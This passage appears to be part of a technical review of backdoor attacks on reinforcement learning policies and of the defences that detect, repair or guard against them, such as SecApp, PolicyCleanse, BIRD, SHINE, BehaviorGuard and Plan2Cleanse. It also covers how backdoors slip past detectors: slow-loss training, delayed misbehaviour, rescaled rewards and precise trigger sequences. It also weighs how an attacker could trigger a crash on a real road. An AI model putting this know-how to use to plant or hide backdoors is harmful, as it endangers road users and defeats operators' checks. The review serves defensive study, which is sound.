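*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) studies a setting closer to a system with several learners. In federated reinforcement learning, each vehicle trains on its own experience and sends a proposed update to a server, which combines the updates into one shared policy. In the paper's tests, an agent that trained alone avoided collisions in 89.5% of scenarios, while agents that trained together avoided collisions in every scenario.

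But a malicious participant can send a harmful update that then reaches every vehicle. The paper's defence, SecApp, filters the updates in three steps. It first looks for updates that resemble most of the others. If $\mu^k$ is the update from agent $k$ and there are $K$ agents, an update passes when

$$\left|\left\{k' : \lVert \mu^{k'} - \mu^{k} \rVert \leq \psi \right\}\right| > \frac{K}{2}$$

so more than half of all the updates must lie within a distance $\psi$ of it. The server then picks the update closest to the average of those that passed, $\mu^{c}$. Finally, it averages all the updates that satisfy

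$$\lVert \mu^{k} - \mu_{prev} \rVert \leq \lambda \lVert \mu^{c} - \mu_{prev} \rVert$$

where $\mu_{prev}$ is the combined update from the previous round. With the paper's usual setting of $\lambda = 10$, an update may lie up to ten times as far from the previous one as the central update does. This last step considers every agent again, so an update that failed the first check can still enter the average.

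The "twin" in the title is a digital twin, a simulation built from measurements of a real place. The researchers filmed traffic on a highway in Baltimore with drones and used the recordings to create varied braking scenarios. A car driven by a learned policy has to avoid a collision when the vehicles ahead and behind slow down. Ten agents trained this way, and two of them were malicious.

SecApp was tested against 13 attacks. Ten were meant to ruin the policy's general performance, and SecApp kept the no-collision rate at 100% against all of them. The other three were backdoor attacks: BadRL, which poisons selected parts of a model, and versions of BACKDOORL and MARNet. Each cell in the table gives the no-collision rate, then the attack's success rate.

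| How the server combines updates | BACKDOORL | BadRL | MARNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 23.7% / 89.5% | 27.4% / 81.7% | 13.5% / 90.1% |
| Median of each number | 100% / 5.6% | 100% / 9.9% | 100% / 6.2% |
| SecApp | 100% / 3.5% | 100% / 3.1% | 100% / 2.9% |

Taking a plain average left the vehicles very vulnerable to attack. Against the three backdoor attacks, SecApp had only a small advantage over simpler defences. Five of the ten older robust methods, including the median, also prevented all collisions, with success rates between 4% and 10%. SecApp's advantage was much larger against the general attacks, where it was the only method that never failed.

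The table also gives only one no-collision rate per attack, without separating scenarios with the trigger from those without it. If the plain-average policy crashed in most scenarios without the trigger, the attack would hardly count as a backdoor. The adapted attacks use false observations and rewards during training, so they don't show whether SecApp would stop a backdoor that another driver can trigger by choosing a speed and a gap.

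SecApp also depends on its settings. Of the five values of $\lambda$ that the researchers tried, only $\lambda = 10$ worked against all eight attacks in that comparison, and of the four values of $\psi$, only $\psi = 1$ did. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to find suitable values using simulated attacks. The defence still worked with 40% malicious agents, but its performance dropped sharply above 50%, because the filter trusts the majority and the attackers are then the majority.

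These agents train in separate copies of the highway and share one policy, unlike a platoon whose members each learn their own policy while adapting to the others. No published work appears to test backdoors on such a platoon, or on a network of traffic signals that learn together. In the StarCraft results, clean teammates made mistakes in response to one bad agent, which suggests that the damage could spread. A signal that releases too many cars could similarly force neighbouring signals into poor decisions, or they might compensate. A city could test this by adding a backdoor to one signal in a simulated network, triggering it, and measuring delays at the surrounding junctions.

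### What a real road would change

The Stop-and-Go controller receives exact speeds and positions from the simulator. A real car has to estimate them with sensors, and the attacker has to judge them by eye. The attack tolerated some error in the two-lane crash, where the actual situation differed from the typical trigger by 0.69 m/s in the victim's speed, 0.56 m/s in the attacker's and 0.48 m in the gap. But the victim's acceleration was barely above zero, so a slightly larger error might have let it brake.

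The gap is especially hard to control because it also depends on the victim. A driver at 14 km/h would have to end up about two metres in front of a car controlled to keep a steady distance. But a failed attempt only involves brief braking, so the attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts worked would be about 65%.

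The crash would be mild, because after a second of acceleration the autonomous car would be going about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) faster than the attacker. A mild crash suits an attacker who wants an insurance payout, but it doesn't show that the attack would work at highway speed. Many production cars also have automatic emergency braking, which might stop the car whatever the learned policy does. The Stop-and-Go experiments don't include such a system.

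The two-car triggers might also fail on a real road. One passing car could hide the other from a sensor, or the perception software could lose track of one of them, and the victim would then see only a near miss that it has learned to ignore. The simulations don't test this, because they give the victim a ready-made list of features instead of camera images or laser scans. Chen, Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the victim as an end-to-end driving system, meaning one that turns raw sensor data into steering and acceleration.

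Physical tests are rare. In the robot Intersection task, a backdoor learned in simulation caused a real collision, but the trigger was a foam shape rather than a driving manoeuvre. Burbano and colleagues ran physical experiments with classical controllers, not learned policies. To find out whether a manoeuvre could trigger a backdoor in its own learned policy, a company would have to test the policy on a closed track, with measured sensor noise and a human driver performing the manoeuvre. Before that, it could add the same noise to its simulator and record how quickly the crash rate falls as the driver's timing gets worse.

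## Checking and cleaning a policy before it is used

Someone who receives a finished policy rarely knows what would trigger a backdoor in it. For example, a company can test how its car reacts to a dangerous manoeuvre only if it knows which manoeuvre to try. The recipient therefore has to search for a trigger, work out whether what they find is a real backdoor, and then repair or reject the policy.

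### The order of work

The tester should keep an untouched copy of the policy and then proceed in this order:

1. Measure clean performance against several opponents or teammates, and compare it with that of an independently trained policy if there is one.
2. Search for a trigger among the moves and objects that the threat model allows an attacker to use after deployment.
3. Confirm each candidate by replaying it with new seeds and starting positions, and by showing it to a clean policy.
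4. Repair the policy, or discard it.
5. Test the repaired policy again, with a fresh search as well as the trigger already found.

The third step filters out triggers that appeared to work only by luck. Suppose a clean policy collapses by chance in 1% of games. A search that tries 1,000 sequences once each will produce about 10 false triggers. If the tester replays each apparent trigger 20 times, the policy will usually not collapse in any replay of a false one, but will collapse in many replays of a working one.

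The fresh search at the end matters because a repair may remove only the version of the trigger that the tester happened to find.

### An opponent trained to make the victim fail

A BACKDOORL victim keeps taking actions that tend to make it lose after the trigger has ended, even if its opponent then does nothing. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this behavior to search for backdoors by freezing the suspect policy and training an opponent against it with PPO.

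In each attempt, the opponent first acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against a four-legged ant, receiving the negative of the victim's reward at each step. It then stands still for 50 steps while the tester adds up the victim's losses. If the total is abnormally large, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000 points; otherwise it loses 1,000. Over many attempts, it learns moves after which the victim fails even while the opponent stands still.

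The pause helps distinguish a backdoor from the ordinary fragility that Gleave's adversaries exploited. Those adversaries could act for the whole game. An opponent that must stop after 10 steps has much less opportunity to confuse a clean policy.

For humanoids, the sign of failure is falling over. For ants, Guo and colleagues first measure the victim's loss $L$ over 50 steps in 500 runs against a motionless opponent, and set the threshold at

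$$T = \text{median}(L) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\left(|L - \text{median}(L)|\right)$$

If the median loss were 10 points and the typical distance from it 2 points, the threshold would be about 22.

This check would miss the backdoor if the trigger were a motionless opponent, as in the main BACKDOORL experiments. The victim would fail in the reference runs too, so its failure would look normal. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each victim a different random trigger. A tester could instead use ordinary opponents for the reference runs.

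The search requires an environment to run the policy in and a record of its rewards, but not the policy's weights, value network or training data.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game. They found a trigger in every backdoored agent and in none of the clean ones, but only by searching with many seeds. With a single seed, the chance of finding the trigger within 2,000 training iterations was as low as 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a tester would need about 25 independent seeds for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor, and three seeds would give a 31% chance. In a separate experiment, searching with three seeds exposed every backdoor, so most of the backdoored agents must have been easier to detect than the worst case. A search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card.

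The perfect score may partly reflect other differences between the clean and backdoored agents. In three of the four games, the clean agents had simple networks without memory, while the backdoored agents had LSTMs that had learned by imitation. Imitation might make a policy more fragile even without a backdoor, and the obvious control would be an LSTM that had imitated only good play. In Sumo, both kinds of agent had LSTMs, but the backdoored ones often fell in response to any unfamiliar movement, including an untrained opponent's, so the search may have been finding brittle policies rather than triggers.

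To repair a victim, Guo and colleagues take the episodes in which it failed, look for better actions at each step, and retrain it on a mixture of corrected and ordinary episodes. This step does need access to the weights. The triggers they found often looked different from the planted ones, but retraining on them still raised the victim's win rate against the real trigger. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents treated with the fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) proposed in the BACKDOORL paper.

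An attacker who knows about this search can train a victim to lose slowly. Guo and colleagues tried this and evaded their own detector in all four games. The new victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail, and the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three games it had little effect, so they conclude that attackers would have little reason to use this method. That is fair for attackers who want a quick defeat, but the brief errors of a Supply-Chain Backdoor victim might never cross the detection threshold.

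In 2026, *Plan2Cleanse* replaced the trained opponent with a tree search. The search builds sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and explores more heavily the branches that lead to low reward for the victim. It found triggers in over 99% of cases in the humanoid race. In the hardest scenarios of a simulated mobile phone network, it raised the detection rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. It still scores a sequence mainly by how much reward the victim loses.

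### Working backwards from the value network

An attacker who pays for the target action changes what the victim expects as well as what it does. The victim's value network learns that good things follow the trigger. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), try to recover the trigger from that expectation. They search for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that makes the value estimate as high as possible:

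$$\max_{\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q_\pi\big(s+\Delta,\ \pi(s+\Delta)\big)\right]$$

Two penalties steer the search towards small, compact changes, because attackers usually prefer small triggers.

With a clean policy, the result should either improve its play or make little difference. A backdoored policy will expect a reward that the genuine environment never pays, and its score will collapse. The detection metric compares the average return with the change, $\bar{R}_\Delta$, and without it, $\bar{R}$:

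$$\phi = \frac{\bar{R}_\Delta - \bar{R}}{R_{range}}$$

where $R_{range}$ is the largest difference in return that the environment allows. BIRD flags a policy if $\phi \leq -0.9$. On a scale of 0 to 20, a fall from 19 to 0.5 gives −0.925 and raises the alarm, while a fall from 19 to 10 gives −0.45 and doesn't.

The tester needs the policy, its value network, a clean environment and enough computing power for fine-tuning. The value network may be hard to get. VDN and QMIX agents come with their own Q-values, but a MAPPO team may come without its critic, and a dishonest contractor could supply a harmless one instead, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

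Searching for unusually high values also suits some attacks better than others, and it would find little with BACKDOORL or Daze. BACKDOORL victims learn by imitation, so they are not rewarded for obeying the trigger. With Daze, a victim that obeys carries on with its normal game, so a triggered observation should have about the same value as an ordinary one.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on TrojDRL, BACKDOORL and MARNet, with five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine main scenarios. They report an F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms:

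$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

BIRD scored 1.0 on MARNet teams trained with the COMA algorithm and 0.909 on Q\*bert. With ten policies, a score of 0.909 can only mean that BIRD caught all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean policy. In You Shall Not Pass, it scored 0.667, the same as a rule that called all ten policies backdoored. The samples are also small, so even if BIRD raises no false alarms on five clean policies, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 45%.

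The repair results are stronger. Chen and colleagues feed the recovered trigger to the policy, find the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most, and reset them to zero. They then retrain the policy with the recovered trigger present and genuine rewards, while limiting how much its ordinary behaviour can change. The table gives average win rates for the five backdoored policies in each scenario. The triggered columns use the attacker's real trigger.

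| Scenario | Before: no trigger | Before: trigger | Plain fine-tuning: trigger | BIRD: trigger | BIRD: no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% | 70.2% |
| MARNet, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| BACKDOORL, You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| BACKDOORL, Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 27.2% |
| BACKDOORL, Run to Goal, ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 44.2% |

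Plain fine-tuning in a clean environment barely helped. BIRD restored most of the lost performance but lowered performance by 2 to 6 percentage points when no trigger was present. Resetting the neurons was essential in the COMA team, where retraining without it left the win rate at 6.7% with the trigger present. Chen and colleagues found that a recovered trigger activates many of the same neurons as the real one even when the two look different. That may be why the repair worked on BACKDOORL, where detection was less reliable.

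### Learning from failures that have already happened

Both of these searches start with no example of the trigger. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, start with recordings of the victim failing, some of them because an attacker used the trigger, and call this a postmortem defence. It can't show that a newly delivered policy is clean, but a company could use it after an incident or when acceptance tests produce unexplained failures.

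SHINE needs the policy's weights, the recordings, and an environment for retraining. That environment doesn't have to be clean. Yuan and colleagues argue that a buyer often can't build a clean one, because a realistic road simulator usually comes from a third party that the attacker may also have access to.

The method first fits a model that predicts each episode's final reward and shows which time steps mattered most. In a failed episode, these steps probably contain the trigger. It then looks for the features that made the victim act as it did. It multiplies each observation $s$ by a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and searches for a mask that hides as much as possible while leaving the action almost unchanged:

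$$\pi(s \odot m) \approx \pi(s)$$

SHINE averages the remaining features over the important steps to get the suspected trigger. When the trigger is an opponent's moves, this average is a sequence of observations. SHINE then retrains the policy in the environment where triggers appear, while keeping the policy's behaviour close to the original whenever the suspected trigger is absent.

Yuan and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged results over 1,000 games. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 17.9% of games in the environment with triggers before the repair and 48.2% afterwards. Retraining in the same environment without identifying the trigger raised the win rate to only 27.8%. In a MARNet team trained with QMIX, the repair raised the win rate from 19.6% to 99.1%. Win rates in a clean environment hardly changed in either case. Applying the repair to clean policies in the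 two-player and team games changed their win rates in a clean environment by at most 1.3 points. A company could therefore repair a suspect policy without first proving that it has a backdoor.

In Pong, 20 failed and 180 successful episodes were nearly as useful as 100 failed and 900 successful ones. The method may need more episodes for games that the victim often loses anyway. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim failed to win 82% of games with triggers present and 50% without them, so roughly three in five of the failures would probably have happened without the triggers, and the method has to find what the remaining failures have in common.

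SHINE assumes that there is one backdoor and that a trigger in the image has a fixed shape and position. It also discards image triggers that cover more than a small share of the observation, such as 5%. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics card, and retraining took another 5.

SHINE's results are also in some doubt. *Plan2Cleanse* reports that SHINE's official code didn't reach the published performance on Atari games, even after several emails with SHINE's first author. This doesn't show that the original figures are wrong, and it doesn't concern the two-player games. But a company should test SHINE on a backdoor it has planted itself before relying on the method.

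### Why a search for lost reward can miss a backdoor

PolicyCleanse and BIRD both treat a large loss of reward as the sign of a backdoor, so they can miss backdoors that do too little damage at a time to stand out, or that hurt someone whose losses don't appear in the victim's reward. For example, a car that takes the attacker's preferred exit may lose only a minute, and a search for crashes would miss it. A tester can look for such backdoors by changing what the search rewards. If the concern is a particular exit, the search can reward the opponent whenever the car takes it.

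A team's reward can hide a backdoor in another way. In the BLAST attack, one agent misleads its teammates after an enemy unit makes certain moves. Fang and colleagues ran BIRD on nine backdoored models, covering three StarCraft maps and three training algorithms. It detected two, the VDN model on the map 3m and the MAPPO model on 2s3z. They tested no clean models, so they could not measure a false alarm rate.

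Fang and colleagues blame the delay between trigger and misbehaviour, because they think BIRD relies on reward falling while the trigger is still present. But BIRD's original metric compares the return over whole episodes, so it would include a loss that came 20 steps after the trigger. Fang and colleagues instead set the threshold by taking the largest consecutive drop in reward during games without the recovered trigger and adding its standard deviation.

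That rule works poorly for StarCraft. Before any rescaling, the team earns 10 points when an enemy dies and may earn nothing on the next step, so ordinary games contain large drops in reward. A team that has stopped hitting anything earns zero at every step, so there is no drop. The rule could miss such a team whether the misbehaviour came immediately or late.

BIRD's original threshold of −0.9 might not have done better. With the returns that Fang and colleagues report for the real trigger, on a scale of 0 to 20, $\phi$ lies between −0.38 and −0.85 for the nine models. None reaches the threshold, even though BIRD would normally have to search for this trigger. With win rates instead of returns, four of the nine would reach it. The calculation is rough, because BIRD adds its trigger at every step and BLAST's appears briefly, but it suggests that the choice of score matters at least as much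 as the delay.

The search may also have failed. BLAST rescales its malicious rewards to the normal range, so the trigger is less likely to make the victim predict an unusually high reward. BIRD also searches for a change to individual observations, while BLAST's trigger requires several positions in the right order. To separate these explanations, a tester could give the detector the real trigger, so that no search is needed. If the detector still missed the backdoor, the problem would be the metric. Repeating the test on versions of BLAST with longer and shorter delays would show how much the delay contributes.

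Fang and colleagues also write that all existing defences assume an immediate response, but PolicyCleanse waits 50 steps, longer than the 20 or 40 steps that BLAST's misbehaviour lasts. They didn't test PolicyCleanse, which would need to be adapted to control one enemy unit, as their own attack, BLAST, already does.

### Looking inside the network

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which both failed on the Stop-and-Go controller, use the network's internal activity instead of its rewards. Fang and colleagues tried both methods on the VDN team on the 8m map, with 28,000 ordinary samples and 950 triggered ones. They sorted the samples by action into five groups for movement and one for attacking.

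For activation clustering, they reduced the activity of the network's second-to-last layer to three dimensions. The triggered samples didn't separate from the ordinary ones. Spectral signatures gives each sample an outlier score. If $h_i$ is the activity for sample $i$, $\bar{h}$ the average, and $v$ the direction in which the activity varies most, the score is

$$\tau_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

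Triggered and ordinary samples had roughly the same range of scores.

The delay seems a weak explanation here too. An agent that misbehaves for 20 steps after the trigger disappears must keep some record of the trigger in its recurrent layer. Fang and colleagues examined a later layer, which mainly determines the next action, and they compared only samples with the same action. Both choices may have removed much of the difference. In a StarCraft battle, the direction of greatest variation could also easily reflect something harmless, such as whether an enemy is in range. Repeating the test on the recurrent layer would take little work.

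A buyer couldn't easily run either test without knowing the trigger, which Fang and colleagues needed to produce their 950 triggered samples. The methods are better suited to screening training data, or logs from a system that someone may already have attacked.

### Fine-tuning without knowing the trigger

When a search finds no backdoor, a company may still fine-tune the policy in the hope that any hidden one fades. Liu and colleagues tried this in Surround on a PPO agent with an LSTM that had been compromised by their Supply-Chain Backdoor, training it further against normal opponents.

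| Further training steps | Trigger success rate | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger moves in 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

After 128,000 training steps, the trigger still worked more than two thirds of the time, and frequent triggering still reduced the victim's return by two thirds. The success rate was no longer clearly falling after about 100,000 steps. These results come from one victim in one game, so they don't rule out that longer training could remove the backdoor.

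This is probably because normal opponents seldom stand still for four steps in a row, so the victim gets few chances to learn that its response to the trigger no longer earns reward. A tester who knows the trigger can have the training opponents perform it often and then play to win, so that the victim loses points every time it obeys. Liu and colleagues didn't try this. Whatever the method, the company shouldn't fine-tune against the opponent it downloaded for the original training, because the target action would still earn reward against that opponent.

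### What a negative search proves

If the search finds nothing, the tester knows only that no trigger turned up within the search space and budget. The number of sequences to test grows quickly with their length. If an opponent has 5 possible moves, there are $5^4 = 625$ sequences of four moves and $5^8 = 390{,}625$ sequences of eight. At one second per test, the four-move sequences take about ten minutes and the eight-move sequences take four and a half days. Testing the eight-move sequences from 100 different starting positions would take more than a year.

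If a tester tries $n$ sequences chosen at random and none triggers a backdoor, then with 95% confidence the share of working sequences is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 failures among the 390,625 eight-move sequences, that share is below about 0.03%, but this still allows for about 117 working sequences, and an attacker needs only one. Random testing is therefore good at finding a backdoor that responds to many similar movements, but poor at finding one that responds only to a precise sequence. The bound also assumes that a working trigger never fails when tested, whereas the Supply-Chain victims in Pong ignored most of their triggers.

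Guided searches such as PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse are usually far more efficient, but they have no such bound. They improve a candidate trigger step by step, which works if a nearly correct trigger already does some harm. If the backdoor responds only to the exact sequence, the search gets no useful feedback until it has found the whole sequence. *Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers and recommends repeating it with different seeds.

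The tester can measure how reliable a negative result is by planting backdoors in copies of a clean policy and asking a colleague who doesn't know the triggers to search for them. If the colleague finds four-move triggers but misses eight-move ones, the company's search of the delivered policy provides almost no evidence about whether it contains an eight-move trigger.

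## Detecting and blocking triggered behaviour at run time

A company may have to use a policy even though its search for a trigger was inconclusive. Or it may know that a policy has a backdoor but be unable to retrain it, because the supplier keeps the weights and only lets customers send observations and receive actions. In either case, the company can add a run-time guard, a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm or changes the action when something looks wrong.

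A guard leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to work in every episode for as long as the policy is in use. Each false alarm also disrupts an agent that was behaving normally. A company that has found the trigger and can retrain the policy should usually retrain it, and add a guard only as a second layer of defence.

### Filtering what the policy sees

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed cleaning each observation before it reaches the policy. The defender records ordinary play and finds the directions in which the observations vary most, which together form a "safe subspace". If $\hat\mu$ is the average observation and the columns of $U$ are these directions, the policy receives

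$$\hat{s} = \hat\mu + UU^\top (s - \hat\mu)$$

in place of the real observation $s$. Anything outside the safe subspace disappears, such as a white square in a corner of the screen that never changes in normal play.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried this filter on a trigger that looks like part of the game. Their Breakout agent misbehaved when one tile was missing from the wall. The filter removed a white square but left the gap, and the agent's score didn't recover.

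*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the result depends on the trigger's direction, using controllers for mobile phone networks. It calculated the fraction of the trigger's length that lies outside the safe subspace. If a trigger moves the observation by 3 units inside the subspace and 4 units outside it, its total length is 5 and the fraction is 80%. The filter removes the 4 units and leaves the 3.

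When the researchers kept their triggers entirely outside the subspace, the filter restored all the lost return, as the formula predicts. They then let the triggers alter the measurements the controller relies on. The filter recovered all the lost return when the fraction was 98.5%, but only 22% of it when the fraction was 67%, and almost none when it was 45% or below. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal observations, recovered at least 94% in the same tests, so a more flexible filter can do much better.

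Neither kind of filter works well against a trigger made of an opponent's moves. The victim needs to see where its opponent is, so removing that information would make it play worse. An opponent that stands still is also in a position that could occur in any game.

### Watching the neurons

Vyas and colleagues also built a detector that uses the network's internal activity. Their agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava, and the trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons in 10,000 clean episodes and set each neuron's range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its activity. The detector flags an episode if too many neurons have activity outside their ranges. It caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one.

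At these rates, if one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for every trigger it catches. It classifies whole episodes, so the 92% doesn't show whether the alarm would come before the harm. It also needs access to the network's neurons, and the researchers tested it only on single agents.

### BehaviorGuard's drift score

BehaviorGuard, the 2026 defence by Yu and colleagues, ignores the trigger and monitors the policy's output. At each step, a policy with $K$ possible actions gives each one a probability. BehaviorGuard measures how many standard deviations each probability lies from its usual value:

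$$z_k = (p_k - \mu_k)\,/\,(\sigma_k + \epsilon)$$

Here $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, while $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The drift score is half the sum of the squares:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

Suppose a policy has three actions with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.2 gets a drift score of 0.25. If a trigger changes them to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score rises to about 38.

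The averages cover all situations together, which limits what the score can detect. For example, if a policy is always certain and chooses left half the time and right half the time, both averages and both standard deviations are 0.5, so every step scores 1. A trigger that makes this policy go left when it should go right doesn't change the score. BehaviorGuard should therefore work best when the target action is one the policy rarely favours.

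### From a score to a different action

The guard turns drift scores into interventions in five steps:

1. Before deployment, the operator records clean runs and calculates the averages and standard deviations. The operator also notes the most common action at each time step, as a reference.
2. The operator sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean drift scores.
3. During use, the guard flags every step whose score exceeds the threshold.
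4. Once five steps in a row have exceeded it, the guard replaces the policy's action with the reference action with probability 0.5. Otherwise, the policy's own action goes ahead.
5. The guard stops intervening as soon as a step falls below the threshold.

The guard corrects only the victim in a competitive game, but it can correct all the agents in a team together. This includes agents with clean policies, because a backdoored teammate may already have led them to make mistakes.

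The guard chooses its reference action crudely. At step 200, for example, it uses the most common action at step 200 of the clean games, regardless of where the ball or the other players are. Yet in Breakout, the guarded agent scored 517.8 with the trigger present, compared with 445.3 for the unguarded agent without it. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to a regularising effect. Another possible explanation is that Atari games unfold in similar ways, so a recorded sequence of actions often fits. It would fit less well against opponents who vary their play. A tester could measure how much the reference actions contribute by replacing them with random ones.

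### How often the guard would misfire

By design, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of clean steps. If these flags were independent, the probability of five in a row would be

$$0.05^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. An agent that acts ten times a second would reach five in a row roughly once every 89 hours.

The flags are not independent, because an unusual situation usually lasts for several steps. Suppose that after one flagged step, the next is flagged 80% of the time. The probability becomes

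$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.02$$

so the guard would be ready to intervene on 2% of all clean steps, about 65,000 times as often. It would replace half of those actions, or about 360 an hour. The operator should therefore count how often five flags in a row occur in clean recordings that played no part in setting the threshold.

In the published tests, false alarms did little damage. When no trigger was present, the guard changed the average win rate by less than 1 percentage point in four of the five multi-agent games and raised it by 2.3 points in the fifth. This result may not hold for agents that meet a wider range of opponents.

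### Opposite signals with and without an opponent

In single-agent games, Yu and colleagues found that a clean policy's drift scores cluster tightly, while a backdoored policy's scores spread out and include more extreme values. They found the reverse in the competitive sumo game, where a clean policy's scores vary widely because it has to respond to a changing opponent. The BACKDOORL victim's scores cluster because it follows a more fixed strategy in pursuit of the attacker's goal.

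A detector that only looks for high scores could therefore miss a backdoor in a competitive game, so BehaviorGuard also measures how abruptly the scores move between common and rare values from one step to the next. The researchers tested the two signals separately on BACKDOORL. The table shows the share of triggered episodes detected when the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| Game | Drift only | Change only | Both |
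|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 78% | 92% |
| Sumo | 45% | 72% | 88% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The added measure matters more than the original score in all three games. But these figures are for detection over a whole episode. The published algorithm for intervening still flags only steps with scores above the threshold, so it is unclear how the guard would respond to suspiciously similar scores.

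The competitive games raise another problem because their simulated robots choose the force on each joint from a continuous range, so there is no list of $K$ probabilities to put into the formula. Yu and colleagues describe these games as their continuous-action test, but they also list continuous-action policies as future work, and their formulas don't cover this case. One could divide each joint's range into intervals, or compare the average and spread of each joint's output with clean play, but the two methods could give different scores. Anyone who wants to use BehaviorGuard on a robot or a car would need to check in the released code which calculation produced the competitive results.

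### Comparison with retraining, BIRD and SHINE

The table gives win rates with the trigger present, averaged over 1,000 games. The attack is BACKDOORL in the first three columns and MARNet in the last two. The bottom row shows the same victims with no trigger and no defence.

| Defence | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo | Run to Goal, ants | QMIX team | COMA team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% | 21.9% | 35.7% |
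| Ordinary retraining | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| *No trigger, no defence* | *48.7%* | *33.0%* | *49.9%* | *99.1%* | *95.1%* |

In the QMIX team, BehaviorGuard restored about 97% of the lost win rate and SHINE about 99%. The two were also nearly equal in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, but BehaviorGuard did clearly better in the ant race and the COMA team. Its main advantage is that it does not change the policy's weights.

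Yu and colleagues write that retraining fails in all the competitive games. That seems too harsh, because retraining restored about 60% of the lost win rate in the ant race. A company with no better tool would gain something from it.

BIRD and SHINE both try to recover the trigger, so attacks with less obvious triggers or rewards should be harder for them to defend against. The next table uses the mitigation rate defined earlier, where 1 means a return to clean performance.

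| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Malicious rewards kept within limits | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Sequential trigger, single agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequential trigger, cooperative team | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch moves clockwise through the four corners of the screen, and the harmful actions begin only afterwards. The team attack resembles BLAST. BehaviorGuard performs only slightly worse in these tests because it doesn't need to know the trigger. The results are averages across environments, so it could still have done badly in a particular game.

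### Plan2Cleanse: looking ahead when a move seems dangerous

Plan2Cleanse uses the triggers found by its search before deployment. In the humanoid race, that search almost always succeeds, while PolicyCleanse, which trains an opponent to find triggers, found one in only 60.9% of attempts with the same budget of 1,000 episodes. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and PolicyCleanse in 59.5%, which is hardly better than the 58.6% for purely random moves.

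At run time, the guard compares each of the opponent's moves with the recorded trigger moves. If a move falls in the region around one of them, the guard takes control for that step:

1. It copies the current situation into a simulator.
2. It simulates hundreds of short futures, adding small random changes to the victim's first few actions.
3. It picks the first action from the future with the highest reward. The policy's own action is always among the candidates.

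With triggers present, Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse and 47.0% for a clean policy. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse did worse than PolicyCleanse, with 31.3% against 40.3%. In a simulated phone network, Plan2Cleanse kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller.

Planning ahead could improve almost any policy, so part of the gain in the humanoid result may have nothing to do with the backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* treats the result as a sign that planning also stabilises the robot's movement. Giving the same planner to the clean policy as a control would show how much of the gain came from better play in general.

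The guard also hands control back once the opponent's moves no longer look dangerous. A BACKDOORL victim has memory and may keep taking losing actions after the trigger ends, so an operator might need to keep the planner running for some time after the last suspicious move.

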